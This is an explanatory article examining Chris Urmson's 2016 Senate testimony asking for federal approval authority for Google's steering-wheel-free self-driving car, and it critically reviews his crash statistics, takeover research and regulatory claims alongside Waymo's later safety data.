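# Chris Urmson's 2016 Senate testimony on self-driving cars

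## The hearing and the law in March 2016

On 15 March 2016 Chris Urmson, the head of Google's self-driving car project, testified before the US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. He asked Congress for a national approach to self-driving cars and for a new power for the Secretary of Transportation to approve vehicles at least as safe as existing standards require. The request mattered because Google was designing a car with no steering wheel or pedals, which could not meet every federal standard for new vehicles. Under the law at the time, a company in Google's position could in practice sell at most 2,500 such cars a year, and only with the government's permission.

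### Urmson and the Google project

Since 2009, Urmson had led the technical development of the project, which later became the company Waymo. Before that, he was on the faculty of Carnegie Mellon University and was Director of Technology for the team that won the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race the Pentagon's research agency organized for driverless vehicles in mock city traffic.

Urmson's written statement, *Testimony of Dr. Chris Urmson* (2016), describes how Google's project changed direction in 2013. For the previous two years, its engineers had worked on highway driving, using modified production cars such as the Toyota Prius and the Lexus RX450h. In the early tests, an employee drove to the freeway, switched on the autonomous mode and monitored the car until the exit. In 2013 the company decided that its technology had to be "capable of doing all the driving." Urmson said that the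 full safety benefit depended on this, as did any service to people without a license. A year later Google announced that it was developing its own prototype from the ground up, which would need no human intervention to travel from one point to another.

By March 2016 the fleet had 33 of these prototypes and 23 modified Lexus SUVs. Google was testing in California and had recently added parts of Austin, Texas, and Kirkland, Washington. Its cars had driven over 1.4 million miles in autonomous mode. Every vehicle still had a test driver aboard, and every prototype had a removable steering wheel and pedals for that driver to use. Urmson wanted a law for a later version of the car than the one he described as in testing.

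### What "Level 4" meant

Urmson called the planned cars "fully self-driving" and linked the phrase to Level 4 on a scale from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets and enforces vehicle safety standards. NHTSA's May 2013 *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles* ranks vehicles by how much of the driving they leave to a person. A Level 4 vehicle performs all the safety-critical driving functions and monitors the road for an entire trip. The occupant enters a destination but never needs to be available to take control, and the vehicle may be empty. A Level 3 car also drives itself, but only under certain conditions, and a driver must be available to take over after a comfortable transition time.

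When the U.S. Department of Transportation announced the scale, it gave Google's car at the time as its example of Level 3. On this scale, Google decided in 2013 to give up on Level 3 and aim directly for Level 4, which no car had yet reached. NHTSA wrote that it knew of no prototype that could operate on public roads without someone in the driver's seat ready to take control, and it thought it was too soon to judge whether a car could ever drive itself safely in all environments.

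In September 2016, six months after the hearing, NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) replaced the 2013 scale with the levels of SAE International, an engineering standards body. Those levels are in general use today.

| NHTSA level (2013) | What is left to the human | Nearest SAE level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All of the driving, perhaps with warnings from the car | 0 |
| 1 | The driving, with help from single functions such as cruise control | 1 |
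| 2 | Watching the road, ready to take over at once, while the car steers and controls its speed | 2 |
| 3 | Taking over when the car signals, after some transition time | 3 |
| 4 | Choosing the destination | 4 and 5 |

The two scales differ slightly at the top. SAE separates a car that needs no human within certain places and conditions (its Level 4) from one that can drive in all the conditions a person could manage (its Level 5). NHTSA's old Level 4 covered both, provided the car handled the whole trip. A system that drives unaided on freeways but leaves city streets to a human can count as SAE Level 4, but it would not have met NHTSA's definition. The difference is small for the kind of car Urmson had in mind. The robotaxis that now carry passengers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and a few other cities are SAE Level 4, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations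 for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), and nobody has yet deployed a Level 5 car.

### The hearing

The committee titled its hearing "Hands Off: The Future of Self-Driving Cars." John Thune, a Republican from South Dakota, was in the chair. The ranking member, that is, the senior member of the minority party, was Bill Nelson, a Democrat from Florida. The notice on the committee's website, *Hands Off* (2016), lists four witnesses besides Urmson:

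- Mike Ableson, vice president for strategy and global portfolio planning at General Motors
- Glen DeVos, a vice president for engineering at Delphi Automotive, a parts supplier
- Joseph Okpaku, vice president of government relations at Lyft, the ride-hailing company
- Missy Cummings, director of the Humans and Autonomy Lab at Duke University

Cummings was the only one of the five witnesses who did not represent a company invested in the technology. The committee asked the witnesses about their work on automated vehicles, the proper role of government "in promoting innovation including removing unnecessary hurdles," and how they planned to win over consumers. The question about hurdles suited Urmson's company, which had come to complain about one. The committee's notice does not mention safety, but Thune put potential safety benefits first in his press release that day, *Thune Examines How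 Self-Driving Vehicles Could Benefit Consumers and Businesses* (2016). He also warned against "regulatory red tape" and imagined a family driving the roughly 350 miles from Sioux Falls to Mount Rushmore without a parent touching the steering wheel.

The car Thune imagined still had a steering wheel, as did the cars that senators tried that morning. The committee had arranged an exhibition outside the Senate office buildings, which it announced in *Self-Driving Cars Exhibit Outside Senate Dirksen Building*. Continental, Tesla, Volkswagen and BMW brought vehicles that could stay in a lane, drive slowly through a traffic jam or park themselves. No exhibitor brought a car that could drive a whole trip by itself.

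Roll Call's *Senators Let the Cars Do the Driving* described test rides by both senior senators, Nelson and Thune. Nelson drove a Tesla with his hands off the wheel until it came to a sharp turn with a concrete barrier straight ahead. The car was turning, he said, "but my instinct took over and I grabbed the wheel." Thune rode in Continental's modified Chrysler, which could not switch to self-driving mode until it crossed into Virginia because District of Columbia law did not allow it. He took this as an example of the patchwork of state rules. He told reporters that he did not want a heavy federal hand but wanted a framework with "general rules of the road."

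Urmson asked for new authority for the Transportation Department, a request Fortune (2016) had reported the day before.

### Who regulates the car and who regulates the driver

Urmson needed Congress because of how the United States regulates cars. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover parts such as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts, airbags and steering columns. Section 30112 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code prohibits the sale of a new vehicle that does not comply with the standards in force when it was made.

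Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards, and no official inspects a new model before it goes on sale. NHTSA then picks vehicles from the fleet to test and takes action if it finds a failure. In its September 2016 policy, NHTSA said it had no authority to approve new vehicles or technologies in advance. The approval power Urmson was asking for would have been an exception to this system.

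The federal standards covered equipment and did not address how well software drives. Under self-certification, a car of conventional design that met them all therefore faced no specific federal barrier to sale, however much of the driving its software did. NHTSA could still order a recall afterwards over any defect that posed an unreasonable risk, even where no standard applied. But a company needed special permission to sell a car without pedals, even if its self-driving system was excellent, and could sell a mediocre system in a car with pedals without it.

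The states license drivers, register vehicles, write and enforce traffic laws, set the rules for insurance and liability, and carry out inspections if they choose to. Under a rule known as express preemption, a state may not keep a performance standard that differs from a federal one on the same aspect of a vehicle. This rule applies only where a federal standard exists. In March 2016 there was none for automated driving, so the states had considerable room to make their own rules.

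The division is easy to apply when the driver is a person, but when software drives, a rule about the driver is also a rule about the vehicle. NHTSA acknowledged this in the same policy, saying it expected its oversight of equipment to come to resemble the licensing of a "non-human 'driver.'"

### Three ways to deal with a standard that does not fit

A car designed without a brake pedal could conflict with a federal standard that requires a brake the driver works by hand or foot. To keep the design, the manufacturer can ask NHTSA for an interpretation, a rulemaking or an exemption.

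An interpretation is a letter in which NHTSA's chief counsel explains how an existing rule applies to the facts a company presents. It is the quickest route but also the narrowest, because it can be used to settle what a word in a standard means but not to change what the standard plainly requires. Google had obtained one such letter in February 2016, but it solved only part of the problem.

A rulemaking changes the standard itself for every manufacturer, with no cap on the number of vehicles. NHTSA publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final rule. This usually takes the longest. The Congressional Research Service found that by July 2026 NHTSA had completed one rule on automated vehicles, on protecting occupants in a crash, and had ten more in progress. NHTSA did not publish its proposal to adapt the standard on hand- and foot-operated brakes until June 2026.

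An exemption leaves the standard alone and lets one manufacturer depart from it for a time. Section 30113, as printed in the U.S. Code (2018), sets the conditions. The Secretary of Transportation, who delegates the decision to NHTSA, must publish the application, invite comments and find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and with the safety law. The manufacturer must also establish one of four grounds:

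- Compliance would cause it substantial economic hardship, and it has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard.
- The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a low-emission vehicle, without lowering that vehicle's safety unreasonably.
- Compliance would prevent it from selling a vehicle whose overall safety is at least equal to that of nonexempt vehicles.

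The ground of equal overall safety is close to the test that Urmson proposed for the new approval authority, but its limits on volume and duration were a drawback for a company with Google's ambitions. Except in cases of hardship, an exemption covers no more than 2,500 vehicles sold in the United States in any 12-month period and lasts at most two years before the manufacturer has to apply for renewal. A hardship exemption can last three years and has no 2,500-vehicle limit, but only a manufacturer that built no more than 10,000 vehicles in its latest year of production is eligible. The applicant must also prove the hardship with three years of balance sheets and income statements, which would have been difficult for Google.

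Exemptions were also slow. In a September 2016 fact sheet, *Accelerating the Next Revolution in Roadway Safety*, NHTSA admitted that its rulings had historically taken several months to several years, and promised to decide simple requests about automated vehicles within six months.

The limit of 2,500 cars a year was ample for testing, since Google had 56. Congress had also just made testing easier for some companies through the FAST Act, a transportation law passed in December 2015. It let manufacturers that had already made and distributed compliant vehicles put noncompliant ones on the road solely for testing, without a petition. This plainly covered General Motors, but it is much less clear that it covered Google, which had never sold a car.

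The limit would constrain a company once it wanted to run a business. The Department of Transportation had made a similar point two months before the hearing, in a policy update by NHTSA (2016). The department encouraged manufacturers to use exemptions for test fleets and conceded that NHTSA's existing authority was "likely insufficient" to reap the full safety benefits of automation.

The limit of 2,500 is still in force. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* (2026) repeats it, along with the same four grounds. In July 2026 Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, became the first company to win an exemption that lets it charge for rides in a purpose-built robotaxi with no steering wheel. It may build up to 2,500 of them a year, according to Popa's *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (2026).

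## The safety record Urmson cited

Urmson told the committee that self-driving cars would save lives. As evidence, he wrote in his statement that traffic accidents killed more than 38,000 Americans in 2015 and that 94% of US accidents were due to human error. He also reported that Google's testing had included 1.4 million miles in autonomous mode, 17 minor crashes, and more than 3 million simulated miles a day. The death figure was accurate to within a few thousand, but Google's mileage was far too small to show whether its cars would reduce traffic deaths.

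### Deaths and human error

Urmson credited the figure of 38,000 to NHTSA, but it was probably the National Safety Council's. The nonprofit had estimated in February 2016 that 38,300 people died on US roads in 2015. Its totals are higher than NHTSA's because it counts deaths up to a year after a crash, rather than 30 days, and includes places such as driveways and parking lots as well as public roads. NHTSA's later figure for 2015 was 35,092.

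The 94% comes from a NHTSA survey of more than 5,000 crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators assigned each crash a "critical reason," meaning the last failure in the chain of events that led to it, and in 94% of cases they assigned it to a driver. NHTSA cautioned that the critical reason was neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault. If a driver brakes too late for a badly marked bend, the critical reason can be the driver's error even though a better sign would have prevented the crash. Urmson went further than this when he used the phrase "due to human error." Google (2016) was more careful in its monthly report for April 2016, which referred to accidents "involving human error."

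Even if Congress knew exactly how many crashes involved human error, it could not calculate from that how many automation would prevent, because software makes mistakes too. Suppose that 94 of every 100 crashes involve human error. If automation prevented half of those and caused 10 new ones, the total would fall by 37. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock accept that self-driving cars are never drunk, distracted or tired. Those factors play a part in 41%, 10% and 2.5% of fatal crashes. But they warn that the cars might do worse than people in some conditions and could bring new risks, such as crashes after a cyberattack.

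A self-driving car also prevents only the errors its own driver would have made. Other drivers can still hit it, as they did in most of the crashes involving Google's cars.

### Seventeen crashes in 1.4 million miles

Urmson compared the 1.4 million miles Google's cars had driven to 108 years of driving by a typical American adult. The cars had 17 crashes over that distance, or about 12 per million miles. That is about six times the 1.9 crashes per million miles recorded in US police reports, though the two rates may not be comparable.

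That comparison is unfair to Google. California required the company to report every crash, however slight, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. Estimates of the unreported share range from 15% to 60%. The national figure also counts each crash once, though a typical crash involves more than one vehicle, while a company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. Waymo cites national data for 2022, when there were 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

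In January, two months before the hearing, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (2016) published a Google-funded study that tried to correct for unreported crashes. Its researchers graded the crashes of Google's cars by severity, using the company's written reports, video and vehicle data. They compared the crash rates with national estimates and with a study that had recorded more than 34 million miles of ordinary people's driving, including crashes that nobody reported. Urmson's statement does not cite the Google-funded study, though it cites other work by the institute on how slowly people take back control of a car.

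| What the rate covers | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| Urmson's figures: 17 crashes in 1.4 million miles | 12.1 |
| Google cars in autonomous mode, all crashes in the Virginia Tech study | 8.7 |
| The same cars, only crashes with an injury, a deployed airbag, a tow or substantial damage | 3.2 |
| US drivers, police-reported crashes | 1.9 |
| US drivers, with an estimate of unreported crashes | 4.2 |

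In the comparison that favors Google, its cars had 3.2 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.2. But over the study's 1.3 million miles, a rate of 3.2 means only about four crashes. With so few, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.8 to 7.9 per million miles, so the true rate could have been well below the human rate or nearly double it. The institute found too much uncertainty to draw a confident conclusion about the more severe crashes, but it was more confident that Google's cars had fewer minor ones.

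The study supports Urmson's statement that other drivers caused most of the crashes. By its method, no Google car in autonomous mode was at fault in any of them. A year earlier, when Google had counted 11 crashes, Insurance Journal (2015) reported that in most of them another vehicle had hit Google's car from behind. But a trained test driver sat in every car and could take over before a crash, so the record reflects the combined performance of the software and the driver.

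### The bus on El Camino Real

On 14 February 2016, a month before the hearing, one of Google's Lexus SUVs drove into the side of a public bus in Mountain View, California. Google published an account that month, now available as Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016). The car was in autonomous mode and had pulled to the right-hand curb of a wide lane to prepare for a turn. Google had introduced this maneuver only weeks before so that other traffic could pass. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked the car's path. It stopped, let some vehicles by, then edged back toward the middle of the lane at about 2 mph and hit the bus, which was passing at 15 mph.

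The software had detected the bus and predicted that it would yield. The test driver, who was watching the bus in the mirror, expected the same, so neither prevented the collision. "We clearly bear some responsibility," Google wrote, because there would have been no collision if its car had not moved. Neither the bus driver nor any of the 15 passengers was hurt, according to DW's *Google self-driving car 'collided' with bus*. In *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street*, Pritchard (2016) of the Associated Press described the collision as apparently the first accident that one of the company's self-driving cars had caused.

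*Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident* (Crowe, 2016) noted that Urmson had signed the accident report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. He had also discussed the collision with the press, but he left it out of his written statement. The statement attributed "the vast majority" of crashes to distracted or inattentive human drivers, a phrase that leaves room for exceptions.

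The bus collision is probably not among his 17 crashes either. Fortune (2016) was already giving the total as 17 in mid-January, a month before the collision, and Google (2016) reported no accidents for January, so the bus should have made it 18. Urmson also said all 17 crashes happened "while driving autonomously," but Kalra and Paddock give only 11 in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015. Google's earlier public totals had combined crashes in autonomous mode with crashes while its staff were driving. Urmson most likely used an old total for the whole fleet, which included crashes with a person at the controls and omitted the bus. If so, the right number of autonomous crashes was about 12, or 8.6 per million miles, and his figure overstated the software's crashes while omitting the one that reflected worst on it.

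After the collision, Google's engineers replayed the incident in a simulator with thousands of variations and changed the software to expect buses and other large vehicles to yield less often. Urmson said in his statement that Google did this for each crash, varying the speeds and positions of the other vehicles and sending any improvement to the whole fleet. The simulator covered 3 million miles a day, more than twice the distance the cars had driven themselves on real roads in seven years.

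Simulated miles are a good way to find and fix known faults. They are weaker evidence of how often a car will crash, because the result depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. In a simulator where buses always gave way, the maneuver that failed on El Camino Real would have succeeded. Urmson gave the committee the simulator's mileage but no results from it, so the 3 million figure measures only how much simulated driving Google did.

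### How many miles it takes to say anything about deaths

None of Google's crashes had killed anyone, but that was to be expected over 1.4 million miles, whether or not the software was good. Human drivers in the United States have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of driving 1.4 million miles without a death is 98.5%. At ten times that rate, it is still 86%.

Kalra and Paddock worked out how much driving would be enough. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile, and R = 1 − F the chance of getting through that mile without one. The chance of driving n miles in a row without a death is then R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. To be 95% confident that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers, a tester needs n to be so large that cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

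Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

With F = 0.0000000109, the top of the fraction is about −3.0 and the bottom about −0.0000000109. Dividing them gives 275 million miles, nearly 200 times what Google had driven. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Even at 50% confidence, a level the car industry sometimes accepts for components, the requirement is about 64 million miles.

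These are minimums, because they apply only if nobody dies. A single death would raise the 95% requirement to about 435 million miles. To measure the death rate of cars about as safe as human drivers to within 20%, a tester would need 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe in this respect by test-driving them before release, and would need other methods. They cited Urmson's testimony as an example of a developer presenting test-driving data to Congress.

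The problem is much less severe for common events. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would support the same kind of claim. Google was close to that distance in 2016, but two of the 11 crashes in autonomous mode had involved an injury.

### Cummings's reply

Cummings (2016), in *Testimony of Mary Cummings, PhD*, cited RAND's figure of 275 million miles at the same hearing. The figure was not yet widely known; Fortune (2016) covered RAND's report as new four weeks later. Cummings also made a comparison that was easier to grasp, writing that Google had advertised "2 million miles accident free," a distance that New York's taxis cover in a day and a half.

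Urmson makes no such claim in his written statement, where he gives a lower mileage and admits to 17 crashes. When Cummings spoke, she used his number instead, saying "New York taxicabs drive 1.4 million miles in just over a day," according to Government Technology's *Cybersecurity, Privacy and Safety Among Self-Driving Car Concerns Raised During Senate Hearing*. The correction hardly affects her point that Google had done little driving.

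Her larger complaint was that companies were substituting demonstrations for rigorous testing. More miles in California or southern Texas would not answer it, because a car can repeat easy miles indefinitely without meeting what engineers call corner cases, the extreme conditions at the edge of what a system can handle. She gave examples:

- **Weather:** standing water, drizzle, sudden downpours and snow.
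- **Police officers:** the cars could not follow an officer's hand signals, which would matter most in bad weather.
- **Interference:** some drivers carry GPS jammers that disrupt nearby cars, and researchers had used a $60 laser device to make a self-driving car detect objects that were not there.

Urmson's statement largely supports Cummings's point about weather. He said Google would like to drive in cities with "different types of challenging weather and terrain" in the coming years. On the other items, outsiders could not tell whether the companies had not tested or had tested without publishing the results, and Cummings allowed for both possibilities. Google published monthly summaries of its mileage and crashes, but she wanted test plans and results that independent experts could check, as part of a program led by NHTSA.

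Cummings supported research on the cars and agreed that human distraction was a real danger, but she argued that no one had shown the cars were ready to operate without a human driver. The evidence Urmson presented did not show that they were.

### Waymo's record since

Waymo, the project's successor, now has the mileage that Urmson lacked. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77). It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about 3 instead of 58.

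Waymo's method addresses most of the problems that made the 2016 comparison unreliable. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA has required since 2021, and counts them regardless of fault. It calculates the human rate from police records and mileage in the same cities, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. Both rates count crashed vehicles.

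Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported. This adjustment helps Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag deployed, which Waymo does not adjust, are also down 82%.

The safety benefit is smallest in the crashes a self-driving car has least control over. Waymo's cars have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, and they were already the most common kind for Google's test cars in 2015.

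The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US auto insurers, has independently checked the record. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers read the crash reports of Waymo and other companies and kept the 22% of crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to TechSpot, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower. For injury crashes, the institute found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

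The institute's results varied by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% above. The institute also criticized the federal reporting system for requiring companies to report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates, and Waymo's results are weak evidence of how safe the others are.

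The Waymo comparison has limits. The cars operate only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, as Quartz (2026) noted. Waymo acknowledges that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, one of the conditions Cummings raised, and that it cannot adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, which makes it the right standard for judging the effect on public safety, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.

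There is still too little data to compare Waymo's death rate with that of human drivers. Waymo's 271 million miles are close to RAND's threshold of 275 million, but that threshold applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and it uses a national rate that includes freeways and rural roads. At that rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles, so even a much lower count could be due to chance. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result and does not report deaths as a separate category. Its other evidence comes from simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, which its researchers reconstructed. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

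## Why Google wanted no steering wheel or pedals

Urmson gave the committee two reasons to build a car that needs no human driver. People are bad at taking over from software that drives well nearly all the time, and many people cannot drive at all. He also argued that once the software did all the driving, a steering wheel or pedals would be a hazard, because a passenger might use them. He had good grounds for distrusting takeovers, though the figure he gave the senators was misleading. He offered no direct evidence that the controls were dangerous.

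### The argument from over-trust

The argument has four steps:

1. When a car drives itself well, the person who is supposed to supervise it comes to trust it and stops watching the road.
2. If the software then needs help, that person responds late, or takes over without understanding the traffic around the car.
3. A car that never needs help avoids this danger.
4. In such a car, a passenger who grabs the controls can only interfere, so the controls should go.

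Google's evidence that people stop watching the road came from its own employees. In the fall of 2012, it lent its Lexus test cars to employees outside the project for the freeway part of their commute. They signed forms promising to pay attention constantly, and they knew they were on camera. One of them still turned around to search the back seat for a laptop while the car was going 65 mph, according to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). Google considered features to keep drivers engaged, then decided to build a car that would not need a driver. It did not report how many employees took part or how often they stopped paying attention.

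Urmson told the senators that "the automation technologies are just so good that people over-trust it," even after a warning. The remark comes from a press report that Consumer Watchdog reposted as *Google Asks Senate Committee For Fast-Tracked Rules On Self-Driving Cars*.

Cummings, his main critic on the panel, agreed with him about human weakness. In a 2014 article attached to her testimony, she and a co-author warned that automation causes boredom, which leads to distraction and slow reactions. One of their examples was a 2009 Northwest Airlines flight that overshot Minneapolis by roughly an hour while the plane was on autopilot and its two pilots were absorbed in a conversation and their laptops.

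### What the 17 seconds measured

Urmson said that people in partially self-driving cars "took up to 17 seconds to respond to alerts and take control." The figure comes from *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (Blanco, Atwood et al., 2015), a study that the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran for NHTSA. A Google employee co-authored the study, and *Moving Ahead with Vehicle Automation* (Blanco, 2015) lists Google and General Motors as the project's vehicle partners.

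In the experiment behind the figure, 25 people each spent 90 minutes in a Lexus on a closed test track. The car simulated Level 3 driving, so they did not have to watch the road, and the researchers gave them a tablet with games and movies. Once in each of three half-hour sessions, they got an alert to take over.

One of the three alerts built up in stages over about 50 seconds. It began with a tone, a message to prepare for manual control and a countdown. After about 20 seconds, a voice asked the person to turn off the automation. More urgent warnings followed, and in the last 10 seconds the car began to brake. People took control after 17.0 seconds on average.

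The 17 seconds was therefore a mean, and some people waited more than 20 seconds, though not necessarily because they were slow. Blanco and colleagues suggested that they were following instructions, since the display showed them a message to prepare and how much time they had. Everyone took over before the third of the four stages.

The other two alerts told people to turn off the automation immediately, while the car braked. People then took 2.3 seconds on average to respond, or 2.1 seconds when a box appeared on the road ahead. At a steady 65 mph, a car covers about 220 feet in 2.3 seconds and 1,600 feet in 17. Urmson's 17-second figure measured how people used the time they had, and is little evidence of how fast they could react in an emergency.

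People who take control quickly may still respond poorly. The researchers timed when people took control, but someone who looks up from a movie and hits the brake may not know what is in the next lane. Google had raised this problem in its account of the 2012 tests.

Another experiment in the same study supports Urmson better, though he did not mention it. It put 56 people in a Level 2 car, which a driver is supposed to watch constantly. While they were busy with a task on a tablet, an experimenter made the car drift out of its lane. When a warning light came on and the seat vibrated, the experimenter had to prompt only 1 person out of 54 to take control. Without an alert, 23 of 49 did not take control until the experimenter told them to. The researchers had assigned the distracting tasks, which made lapses more likely, but they considered the situation realistic.

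The danger is therefore greatest when the software makes a mistake without detecting it, because no alert sounds. The bus collision a month before the hearing resulted from this kind of mistake.

### From no driver to no controls

A car that never needs a person to take over can still have a steering wheel. Urmson wrote that controls that let a passenger change the car's path, or work its turn signals or headlamps, "may make the operation of the car less safe." He cited the research on people who unexpectedly have to return to driving as support. But the Virginia Tech researchers tested people who were supposed to take over, not passengers who grabbed the wheel when nothing was wrong, and Urmson cited no cases of passengers doing that. Google could also have kept the wheel and locked it while the software was driving.

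Removing the steering wheel and pedals would also mean that no one in the car could take over if a system failed. Google's backup was a second set of self-driving systems for braking, steering and computing.

Urmson's other reason, mobility, also supports self-driving cars in general but not the removal of the steering wheel and pedals. He told the committee about a woman in Southern California who had lost her ability to drive 15 years earlier and now depended on paid drivers, buses and trains. He also quoted Justin Harford, a legally blind man who had told California's regulators that the issue was "who gets to access transportation and commerce and who doesn't." Both needed a car that would carry them without a licensed driver, but they could have used one that still had a steering wheel.

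The National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency, shared the hope that self-driving cars would help people with disabilities. Terry (2016), in *Written Submission of Chair Clyde Terry to Senate Commerce Committee*, called the lack of reliable, accessible transportation one of the biggest deterrents to employment for people with disabilities. Some cannot drive even a modified car. But Terry warned that they would not benefit unless developers designed for accessibility from the start, including for people with intellectual and sensory disabilities. Removing the pedals would not help a passenger who could not get through the door or read the display. Terry compared self-driving cars to the early internet, whose developers left many disabled users with text that screen readers could not read and audio without captions.

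### How the design met the law

In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how the federal safety standards applied to a car with no controls for people. The rules defined a driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system," and in Google's design no occupant could steer. On 4 February 2016, NHTSA (2016) agreed to treat the self-driving system as the driver, reasoning that the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving." It also agreed that no standard expressly requires a steering wheel.

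These answers did not make the car legal to sell. Several standards specify a control for a human hand or foot, and others rely on tests that NHTSA could not apply to software.

| Equipment | What the standard requires | NHTSA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | A foot control for the main brakes | The design does not comply |
| Turn signals | Cancellation by turning the steering wheel, and also by a manual control | Automatic cancellation fits the intent, but the manual control is still mandatory |
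| Headlamps | A switch between beams that the driver works by hand or foot | Software control does not satisfy the wording |
| Mirrors and rear camera | A specified view behind the car for the driver | The view may go to the software, but NHTSA has no test of whether the software gets enough information |
| Stability control | A test that measures the angle of the steering wheel | Google cannot certify a car that has no wheel |

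The stability control test weakened Google's apparent victory on the steering wheel, because Google could not certify the car without one even though no standard explicitly required it. For each of these problems, NHTSA suggested an exemption while it considered changing the rule.

In five footnotes, NHTSA also suggested that Google reconsider its views that people would never need a steering wheel, pedals or the other missing equipment, and that leaving it out carried no risk.

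Urmson's account to the senators was selective. He reported that NHTSA had accepted the software as the driver, and called this "a very positive step forward." He said that the standards still required manual controls for turn signals and headlamps, but he did not mention the foot brake, the missing tests or the footnotes. He described the rearview mirror as unnecessary in a car with no human driver, whereas NHTSA wanted a way to check that the sensors gave the software an adequate view. He also quoted NHTSA as writing, in both the letter and a budget request, that "new authorities may be needed" for fully autonomous vehicles, but those words are not in the letter.

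### The case for keeping a driver

California had taken the opposite approach. A 2012 law required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write rules for self-driving cars "with or without the presence of a driver inside the vehicle," according to the DMV's *Summary of Draft Autonomous Vehicles Deployment Regulations* (2015). But the draft rules the DMV released on 16 December 2015 covered only cars with a driver. They required a licensed operator inside the car who could take control at any time, which ruled out a car with no steering wheel or brake pedal. Google said it was "gravely disappointed," Fortune (2015) reported.

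Urmson complained to the senators that California had excluded fully self-driving cars despite strong public support. A DMV spokeswoman partly confirmed this, telling the press that opposition at the public hearings had come mainly from the group Consumer Watchdog. She added that the bus collision had made people "think a little differently."

Cummings backed California's requirement "because of the lack of safety evidence." The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected to NHTSA's letter. A week later it responded with "NHTSA's, Google's War on Drivers," which is listed on its page *NHTSA Tells Google Computers can Qualify as Drivers*.

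On the day of the hearing, Consumer Watchdog used Google's own records to argue against the design. Drivers had taken over from Google's software 341 times during testing in California, 272 times because the software handed over control and 69 times because the test driver decided to intervene. The group concluded that a car on city streets needed a steering wheel, a brake pedal and someone able to use them. At a NHTSA meeting in April, its representative John Simpson handed Urmson a steering wheel. He also asked what would happen to a passenger with no controls if the computer suddenly went offline, according to The Auto Channel's *NHTSA Must Protect Safety, Require Steering Wheel, Driver In Robot Car Guidelines* (2016).

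### What 341 takeovers show

Test drivers took over from Google's self-driving cars 341 times in 424,331 miles from September 2014 to November 2015, or once every 1,244 miles. The software handed over control about once every 1,560 miles, and the test driver stepped in about once every 6,150. At the overall rate, someone driving 13,000 miles a year, the distance Urmson gave for a typical American adult, would have to take over about ten times a year.

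Google's cars drove much farther between takeovers than its competitors' cars did. Among the companies that reported their mileage, Volkswagen was next best, with one takeover every 57 miles. Delphi, whose vice president testified beside Urmson, had one every 41. These rates follow from the figures in Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers*. The comparison is rough because companies may have differed in how readily their software gave up control.

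A takeover does not necessarily mean that a human prevented a crash. In its report for the following year, Waymo said it set its thresholds conservatively and reviewed each takeover to see whether it mattered for safety. Some of the 272 handovers may therefore have been precautions, and Simpson was too harsh in describing them all as failures of the technology. But Consumer Watchdog was right about the state of the software in early 2016, because a car with no driver has to deal with each of those situations itself, even if only by stopping safely, and the record did not show that Google's car could.

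The remedy in California's draft was weaker. The people who took over 341 times were trained test drivers whose job was to watch the car. The draft would have given that job to ordinary customers, though only after training from the manufacturer and a special certification on their licenses. Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, which was developing its own self-driving cars, said at the time that he expected a trained safety driver to stay vigilant but thought ordinary people would struggle to do so for hours.

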